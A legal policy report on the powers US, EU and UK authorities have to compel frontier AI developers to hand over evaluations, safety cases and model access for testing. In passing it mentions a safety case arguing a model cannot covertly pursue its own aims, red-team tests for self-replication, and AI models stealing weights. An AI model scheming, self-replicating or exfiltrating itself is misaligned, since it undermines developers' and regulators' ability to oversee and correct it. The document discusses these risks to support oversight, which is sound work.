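# Legal powers to require AI developers to submit safety cases or evaluations

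## What a regulator can ask for, and when a request becomes a duty

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release them partly based on the results. Governments increasingly want to see those results, read the developer's reasons for thinking a model safe enough, and send in their own testers. Whether a public body can require any of this depends on the law it acts under. The European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers of such models since 2 August 2026. The national testing bodies of the United States and the United Kingdom work with developers that have agreed to give them access.

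The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). CAISI is a centre in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI. The UK AI Security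 Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a government Frontier AI Taskforce and tests models with their developers' cooperation.

### Evaluations and safety cases

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers might give a model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or try to get it to comply with requests it normally refuses and record how often they succeed. The result is a score or a test report.

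A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces its spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following fixed design rules made developers think hard enough about safety. The same paper divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

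Under this definition, a folder of test reports is not a safety case, because nobody has explained why the tests are enough. A developer's safety framework, its company-wide policy for assessing and reducing risks across all its frontier models, is not a safety case either, because it does not explain why the company thinks a particular model is safe enough.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an example on hacking, and a shortened version shows how the pieces fit:

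- Claim: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- Argument: nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into specific routes to harm. One route is that the model lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer then chooses practice tasks that stand in for the skills such an attack needs.
- Evidence: on the tasks for finding vulnerabilities, the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

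The evaluation result is the base of the argument. Critics can attack the assumptions that connect it to the claim, above all the assumption that the practice tasks resemble real attacks, and Goemans and colleagues want developers to write these assumptions down beside the argument. Their example relies on the model being unable to do harm. A developer whose model passes the hacking tasks has to argue something else, for instance that its safeguards hold or that the model reliably behaves well, and needs different evidence. A legal demand worded only around capability tests could miss that evidence.

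People disagree about how much the term "safety case" covers. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and much-cited paper on AI, limits it to a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a specific setting. That leaves out lesser harms and most of what happens before deployment. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases in safety engineering run from the start of development to decommissioning, while those for AI have mostly covered the moment of release. If a law or a regulator's letter uses the term without defining it, the developer can choose the narrow meaning and claim to have complied.

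It is also unclear how many finished safety cases exist. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. Google DeepMind has gone further in public. It published a safety case for the internal deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims.

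Outside researchers then reviewed that document in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found it unusually explicit for the field but could not check much of it. It did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and safeguards. It also left unclear which employees would use the model and under what oversight. The hazard analysis that an engineer would expect behind such a case was not public, if it existed. A regulator that asks for the safety case alone may therefore get a readable argument that it cannot verify, so the demand has to name the supporting material too.

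### Four demands that need different powers

A regulator that wants assurance about a model can ask the developer to do four different things, but legal authority to require one does not extend to the others.

A regulator can ask a company for documents that already exist. The company searches its files and sends what it finds. Disputes tend to be about relevance, confidentiality and trade secrets. A general power to obtain information will often be enough for this kind of request.

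Asking a company to write a new document demands more than asking for an existing one, because someone has to do the analysis, commit the company to conclusions and answer for them later. A power to obtain documents may well cover only those the company already has, so a developer that has never written a safety case would have nothing to hand over. To require a new document, the law needs wording that obliges the company to prepare a report or to demonstrate something. Even then, lawyers can argue over whether written answers would suffice instead of a full argument.

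Access for testing produces information that nobody has yet, including the company. Testers need at least an account on the system, and often need more access than customers get. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it noted that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such access creates a security risk, because someone who would misuse the model can get hold of a copy or an account without safeguards. A duty to submit documents does not obviously include a duty to give testers access to the model.

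The last demand is that the developer wait for permission. In a permission regime, an activity is unlawful until a public body has accepted a required document or granted a licence, so a slow regulator delays the product. With the other demands, the developer can usually keep using its model while it prepares an answer. Developers treat this difference as important. When OpenAI proposed international standards for testing and incident reporting in September 2026, it stressed that they would not automatically create licensing, mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

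### Whether a request binds

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it. Any official can write to a company to ask for its test results and set a deadline, and many companies will answer out of goodwill or prudence. But an information request, meaning an official demand for documents or answers, is binding only if a law sets a consequence for refusing, however firmly the request is worded.

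A legal duty can take effect before the regulator has the power to enforce it. The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or fine anyone under them until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year the Commission had to rely on persuasion. In May 2026 it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI, which depends on cooperation, had already tested Mythos. A body without compulsory powers can therefore get more access than one that is about to gain them, but only while the company is willing.

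Six questions sort the binding requests from the rest.

1. Which law authorises it? A binding request should point to a provision. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, for example, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains; the AI Office sent its first such requests in late August 2026. A minister's speech or a company's public pledge is no substitute.

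2. Whom does it cover? Each law draws its own line around the companies it regulates, for instance by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by whether the company offers a model in the territory. A developer can be large and well known and still fall outside.

3. What does it reach? The kind of demand matters here, and so does the stage the model has reached. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrast broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. A principle adapts better to new risks, but it gives a regulator less to point to when a company says that no one ever required this particular document. As for the stage, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's frontier AI transparency act and the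 EU AI Act, applies its risk assessment process to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. That is one company's reading of its duties. A regulator may read them more widely.

4. Who may issue it? The body that signs the letter must be the one that holds the power, or must have received it by delegation, a lawful transfer from the holder. Expertise and political backing do not fill the gap. In autumn 2026 CAISI's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The change may affect who directs their work, but it adds nothing to what they can demand from a company. Legislation could: a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure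 advanced by House Science* (2026). Even a statute, though, can give a body a name and a budget without giving it any power over companies.

5. What follows a refusal? The answer may be a fine, a court order, a ban on selling the model, or nothing at all. Silence and falsehood can also have different consequences. For certain AI systems under its supervision, Mondaq notes, the AI Office can send a "simple" request that the provider need not answer, yet a provider that does answer and misleads the office risks a fine. Commercial pressure, such as the fear of losing a government contract, can be just as effective as a fine, but it does not turn a request into a legal duty.

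6. Which court reviews it? The developer needs to know where it can argue that the request goes too far, and whether it must comply in the meantime. Challenges to Commission decisions go to the EU courts in Luxembourg. Challenges to US federal agencies mostly go to the federal courts, and a British company would normally seek judicial review. A power that no court has yet interpreted is less certain than its wording suggests, and most powers over frontier AI are in that position.

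### The example demand

One hypothetical demand makes these questions concrete. A regulator writes to a frontier developer with annual turnover of 10 billion euros. The developer uses the model in question inside the company and has not released it. The letter gives the developer 30 days to supply:

1. the results of the tests it has already run on the model;
2. a newly written safety case for the model;
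3. access to the model for outside testers.

The example includes internal use because many duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and a model can do harm before then, through employees who rely on it or through its own actions on the company's systems. It includes outside testers because a regulator with the power to test a model itself may not be allowed to send a contractor or another agency instead. Turnover matters where a law sets fines as a share of it. The AI Act's 3% ceiling would be 300 million euros for this company.

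The 30-day deadline is hardest to meet for a safety case. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's document each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, only critiquing an argument that someone else had written. The comparison is loose, because a developer knows its own model and can assign more people to the work. Still, 30 days looks short for a company that has no draft, and a court might consider whether the time allowed was reasonable.

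The letter does not require the developer to stop using the model while the regulator reads the reply. Adding that requirement would turn the demand into a permission regime, which needs its own legal basis. The following sections apply each law to the three items in turn, and the answer often differs between them.

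## Finding a power in existing US federal law

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so a federal official who wants to send the example demand has to find authority in a law written for another purpose. A legal memorandum, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveys eleven groups of such laws, from consumer protection to the Atomic Energy Act, and concludes that they could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models. The example demand is much narrower, since it covers only information and access. Two serious candidates for authorizing it are the Defense Production Act, which the memorandum ranks first, and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency.

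### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President direct private industry for national defence, mainly by making companies put certain government contracts ahead of other work (Title I) and by paying for new production capacity (Title III). To do either well, the government needs to know what industry can make. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) therefore lets the President obtain information from any person, require them to keep records and submit reports, inspect their books, premises and property, and take their sworn testimony. He can do this by regulation, subpoena or other means.

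Its main limit is that the information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, a purpose that expressly includes studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. The President has wide discretion, but only within that purpose. If the government demanded test results only because a model might harm the public, the developer could object that the Act is not a product safety law.

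Much therefore depends on what "national defense" means. Congress has widened the definition several times. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A model that can help someone break into a power grid's control systems fits the infrastructure wording fairly easily.

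Before using the power, the government must also define the purpose of its inquiry and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data, according to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*. This condition has had little attention in the debate about AI, but a developer that already gives test results to CAISI could use it to argue that the government has what it needs. That argument would be weaker against a request for a safety case, because probably no agency has one.

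Executive Order 13603 delegated the President's power to issue section 705 demands to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls. CAISI is also part of the department, but it would need a further delegation to issue a section 705 demand in its own name.

Wilfully refusing a valid demand is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt.

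### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security later relied on section 705.

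On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have replaced the survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. The requirement would have applied to US companies planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations within six months, and to owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Neither threshold depended on whether the company had released a model, so a model used only internally would have counted.

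Each quarter, a covered company would notify BIS of its current activities and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) adds that BIS could then ask clarification questions, which the company would have to answer within seven days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

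On safety, BIS wanted the results of any red-team tests in four areas:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

It also called for a description of what the company had done to meet its safety objectives. The list was not exhaustive, and Bullock points out that BIS could have asked about other subjects.

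Despite that breadth, the proposal covered only tests that a company had already run. It contained no general duty to test, so a developer that had never examined its model for biological risks could truthfully have said it had no results. The proposal also would not have given BIS an account to use the model or a right to approve its release.

### What the revocation left standing

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its proposed rule, so the rule was not binding. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on dual-use foundation models. Section 705 remained in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by revoking an order. The delegation to the Commerce Department also survived because it rests on a separate order, 13603, which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current in August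 2026. A president could issue a new order to collect the reports, and BIS could send developers another survey without one.

Whether section 705 is in force on a given day takes some checking, because most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and its recent extensions have been short:

- The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
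- The annual defence policy act for 2026 then moved the date to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.
- Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), replaced that date with 11 December 2026. The President signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

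Section 705 is therefore in force until 11 December 2026. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) considered another short extension one possible outcome for the laws expiring that day. The next defence policy act would be an obvious way to extend section 705, since Congress used the last one to do so, but in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the next act's future as uncertain.

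If Congress did not renew the Act in time, the government could still argue that section 705 remains available, because the President holds that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A developer could answer that the expiry clause exempts four provisions by number, and section 705 is not one of them. The government's argument seems stronger, because the two-year period would have no effect if section 705 expired with the rest of the Act. But a court might let BIS use those two years only to finish inquiries begun before the Act expired.

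A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would make this power more secure by extending the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and raising the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee that would have to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. BIS could then more easily present questions about AI as part of administering the Defense Production Act. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by August the Senate had no companion bill.

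### Whether an industrial survey can carry safety reporting

BIS gave four reasons for its proposal. Defence manufacturers will build frontier models into equipment, so the government needs to know who is developing them. Equipment that behaves unpredictably causes accidents, so the government needs to know how developers test for reliability. An enemy could disable or manipulate a model, so the government needs to know about developers' security. Adversaries could also use models to build weapons or attack computer systems, so the government needs the results of dangerous-capability tests to decide whether to respond by investing in the defence industry.

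The steps on supply, reliability and security are well supported, because they treat the model as something the armed forces may buy. The step on misuse covers most of what a safety regulator cares about, but its link to the Act is weaker, because someone who learns that a model can help make a pathogen would think first of restricting the model and only later of subsidising manufacturers. BIS might have justified this step more easily under the infrastructure part of the definition, but it left that part out when it quoted the definition to set out its authority.

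Critics went further and called the whole use of the Act unlawful. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the proposal that the Act is an emergency statute and should not be used for peacetime regulation with no direct connection to defence production. Others said that a law about production cannot authorise restrictions. BIS also had not used section 705 to keep an industry under permanent observation. It has mostly used the section for one-off assessments of particular industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994. President George H. W. Bush had misgivings even about these ordinary surveys, and remarked when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses.

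Bullock considers these objections reasonable on policy grounds but legally weak. Nothing in section 705 limits it to emergencies or to a single survey. Presidents of both parties have used other parts of the Act for purposes well outside weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock is probably right about the text, because a president's remark does not amend a statute and the Act's definition of national defence already includes things that have little to do with arms production.

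His reading is less secure on the government's motives. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the same department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed it was contrived. A developer could make the same argument if internal papers showed that BIS wanted test results for general safety oversight and added the references to the defence industry afterwards. BIS would be safer if it used the answers for decisions under the Act and could prove it.

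Two recent lines of Supreme Court case law would shape any lawsuit. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and broad or vague wording is not enough. The Court relied on the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. A developer would argue that supervision of frontier AI is at least as significant, and that Congress did not grant that power in a provision about industrial surveys.

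The government has a good answer to a major questions objection as long as it asks only for information. In the best-known cases, the agency was controlling conduct or spending large sums, whereas section 705 expressly mentions reports, and filing one leaves the company free to train and release its models. That answer would fail if BIS told developers to wait for its approval, and would weaken if the questions became so burdensome that they determined how companies ran their safety work. It is less clear whether the doctrine applies when Congress has given a power to the President personally. Federal appeals courts disagreed about that in litigation over President Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors.

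The other case is Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), in which the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, so BIS could not win merely by showing that its reading of "national defense" was plausible. But the Court also accepted that Congress can give an official discretion, for example by using words such as "appropriate". Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". A court would probably decide for itself whether safety information can serve the Act and, if it can, leave the President considerable room to choose the questions.

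A one-off survey that asked for existing test results and explained their relevance to defence would have a good chance of being upheld in court. Permanent quarterly reporting is harder to predict, because the statute's wording supports it but past practice does not. Nobody challenged the Biden programme in court while it was running. A challenge would probably have had to come from a developer, and the leading developers did not want to bring one. Anthropic instead asked BIS for half-yearly reports and more time to answer, and OpenAI asked it to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

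### The Federal Trade Commission's orders and demands

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports, or written answers to specific questions, about their business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC does not have to prove a link to national defence or suspect anyone of breaking the law. It uses these orders mainly for industry studies. In September 2025 it sent them to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to learn how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

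Section 6(b) is unusually useful for obtaining a document that does not exist yet. Large companies contested this use in the 1970s, when the FTC ordered them to report their finances by line of business and many did not keep their accounts that way. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the orders in 1978. Preparing a safety case takes more judgement than rearranging accounts, but the ruling supports the general idea that "special reports" can involve new work. Section 6(b) gives the FTC no right to inspect property, so it is narrower than section 705 in that respect, and an order to file a report would be an odd basis for demanding login access to a developer's systems.

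When the FTC is investigating possible violations, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request much like a subpoena, for documents, tangible things, written reports, answers or testimony. The information must be relevant to a possible violation of the laws the FTC enforces, chiefly the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a demand that covered false statements about real people and how the company assessed risk before releasing a new model. An investigation into whether a developer broke its public safety promises could justify detailed questions about its tests. FTC lawyers might even argue that a copy of the model's weights is a tangible thing or stored data, though that would be a bold reading, and obtaining the weights would create a serious security risk.

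The FTC can therefore use section 6(b) or a civil investigative demand to obtain existing documents and written analysis, but it cannot be confident of obtaining model access under either power. In September 2026 an FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. FTC staff can begin an inquiry with a voluntary letter, so a company's lawyers should first check whether a letter is voluntary, relies on section 6(b) or is a civil investigative demand. Any consent order would come later, at the end of a case.

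### Export controls and congressional subpoenas

Unlike section 705, export controls let BIS make an activity unlawful without a licence. The activity has to be an export, but the rules define exports broadly. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count, as can sending it to an office abroad. BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that a given transaction needs a licence. The rules generally do not cover material that anyone may freely obtain and pass on, so they mostly do not apply to openly published weights.

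BIS went further in January 2025, when it added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. While a control like that is in force, a developer that needs a licence has to supply the information BIS uses to decide, and BIS could ask for test results or a reasoned account of the risks. It could conceivably also make access for testers a condition of the licence. These powers apply only if the developer wants to export something. A company that kept its model in the United States, with no foreign nationals receiving controlled technology, would not need to apply. BIS can also demand records from companies subject to the export rules, but only to enforce those rules.

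Congressional committees can subpoena existing documents and compel witnesses to testify, provided that they have a legitimate legislative purpose and respect constitutional limits. Considering a bill on frontier AI would normally count as a legitimate purpose. A committee could then obtain internal test reports, emails about a release decision and any draft safety cases. Subpoenas are poorly suited to making a company write a new safety case, but members can get much of the reasoning by asking an executive under oath why the company thought the model was safe. A subpoena does not give committee staff a right to test the model.

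Refusing a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanour, but the committee cannot punish it alone. The full chamber normally votes to refer the matter to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. The chamber can instead go to court. Subpoenas from House committees lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends in January 2027. Legal 500 expects Democrats to take over both chambers then, with new committee leaders who may reissue or drop old demands.

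### The example demand under section 705 and section 6(b)

The table shows how the two most useful powers would apply to the hypothetical letter, assuming BIS signs the section 705 version, the FTC issues the section 6(b) version, and the developer is a US company.

| Part of the demand | Section 705 | Section 6(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test results | Yes, if BIS ties them to a purpose of the Act | Yes |
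| New safety case | Arguable; detailed written answers are more certain | Probably, as a special report |
| Access for outside testers | Doubtful, though the power to inspect property gives BIS an argument | No |
| Penalty for refusal | Fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both; contempt if a court has ordered compliance | Daily penalty of roughly $700 after a notice of default and 30 more days; contempt if a court has ordered compliance |

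Both laws apply in much the same way if the model is only used internally. Section 705 covers any person, and the 2024 proposal covered training runs that had not started. The FTC can ask a company engaged in commerce about its conduct whether or not it sells the model.

The 30-day deadline matches the time BIS proposed for answering its questions. Anthropic asked for longer, even though those questions were mostly about facts the company already knew. Section 6(b) requires a reasonable period, and FTC orders often allow about 45 days, which can be extended by negotiation. The developer could therefore ask for more time under either law.

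It is unclear whether a safety case, which is an argument, counts as a "report" under section 705. BIS can clearly ask which hazards the company considered, what tests it ran, what safeguards it relies on and why it approved the model for internal use, and the answers would together contain most of a safety case. Ordering the company to argue that the model is safe enough goes further, because the company would have to adopt a conclusion, and a court might see that as more than obtaining information. An official who mainly wants the content should ask the separate questions and specify the evidence to attach. The same drafting would help the FTC, since section 6(b) expressly mentions answers to specific questions.

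Section 705 has the most untested potential as a way to give testers access to models. A model is the company's property, and the President may inspect property. BIS could argue that inspecting software means running it, just as inspecting a machine may mean switching it on. The developer would reply that testing goes beyond inspecting what is there, because it creates new evidence by feeding the model thousands of prompts and perhaps removing its safeguards. It would add that the power is delegated to BIS, not to an outside laboratory. The 2024 proposal did not seek this kind of access, so BIS would have no practice of its own to cite.

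The government could use Title I of the Act indirectly, by placing a priority order for access to the model and then running its own tests. This would work better after release, because the regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and this developer has not put the model on sale.

The section 705 fine is about a millionth of the developer's annual turnover of 10 billion euros, and a full year of FTC daily penalties would come to around a quarter of a million dollars. Neither would deter a company that had decided to resist. The risk of prison under section 705 is more likely to worry the executives who sign the refusal. Under both laws, the agency can also seek a court order, and if the company still refuses, the judge can impose whatever sanctions the judge thinks necessary to make it comply.

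## Using the EU's powers to demand documents and test models

EU legislators wrote the 2024 AI Act partly to give the Commission powers that American officials have to look for in older laws. An AI Office official sending the example demand could cite a specific article for almost every part of it, but could not be sure that the Act covers a model its developer has not released.

### The duties behind a request

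According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and the evaluation results. Providers must also cooperate with the Commission as necessary, but only when it is exercising powers that the Act already grants, so the duty to cooperate gives officials no new powers.

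Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US proposal of 2024. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, it must also assess and mitigate risks that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the two remaining duties, which are to monitor, report and address serious incidents and to ensure adequate cybersecurity.

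Article 55 imposes a duty to test, which the American proposal did not. A provider that told the Commission it had no results might therefore be admitting that it had broken the law.

### How a Model Report compares with a safety case

Neither article mentions safety cases. The nearest equivalent is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and identifies Meta as the best-known company that did not sign.

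Under the code's safety and security chapter, a provider prepares two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the provider assesses and manages systemic risks across its models, including its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security Model Report covers a single model, and the provider sends it to the AI Office when it brings that model to market. The report describes the model, the risks the provider found, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. The provider must also justify in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and state what safety margins it left and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

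The Framework and the Model Report together contain Buhl and colleagues' four parts of a safety case (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope). The Framework supplies most of the objectives and the Model Report most of the rest. The code is less strict about how the parts connect, so a provider can satisfy it with a narrative and a set of test results, without breaking the main claim into smaller ones or writing down the assumptions that link each test to a claim. The Model Report deals with systemic risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, whereas a safety case can also cover lesser harms. A good Model Report could serve as a safety case for those systemic risks, but following the code does not guarantee that the report will be good enough.

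A company outside the code has no Model Report to send. *Article 55* instead requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", and Article 53 contains a similar rule. A duty to demonstrate compliance can support a demand for new analysis, so the Commission may have a firmer basis for demanding a reasoned argument from Meta than from a signatory that has already filed its report. Christoph adds that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests, and more detailed ones.

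### Requesting documents under Article 91

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is made.

The Commission can easily demand existing test results, because Article 53 lists evaluation results as part of the documentation. A safety case is harder to demand. The Commission can ask why the provider thinks the model's systemic risks are acceptable, since the answer is directly relevant to whether the provider has assessed and mitigated them. The provider would have to write that answer even if no written version existed. But "information" does not clearly include a document in a prescribed form, and a provider could reply with a set of answers that contains no overall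 argument. As under section 705, an official could reduce that risk by asking for each element of the safety case separately.

The information requested must also be necessary for assessing compliance, so general interest in a model is not enough. In practice, this limit is loose for the most capable models, because Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks covers most of what a safety regulator would ask about.

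The article sets no minimum period for a reply, so the Commission could set a deadline of 30 days. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to take account of the interests of everyone concerned when setting the deadline. A provider can apply for more time before the deadline passes if it gives reasons. The developer in the example could reasonably ask for an extension on the safety case, but would have little justification for delaying test results that it should already have on file.

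### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used Article 91 three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, almost certainly on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used the power that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post published that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, and quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

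On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. That seems to be the total for safety and copyright questions combined, because Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. Euractiv and Mondaq attach the figure to the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

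In the safety requests, the Commission asked how companies protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, from theft by a person or an AI. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor how models are used after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work, which suggests that it wanted to influence companies' testing as well as learn about it.

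The Commission sent the copyright requests to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The requests are relevant here mainly as examples of the Commission using Article 91 after informal contact had failed.

By mid-September the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have issued an access decision or a fine.

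### Whether a "simple request" obliges an answer

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a label that in EU law often means a company may decline to answer. In competition cases, for example, the Commission can send a simple request or compel an answer by formal decision. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, created the same choice in a new Article 75a. A simple request under that article must state that the recipient need not reply.

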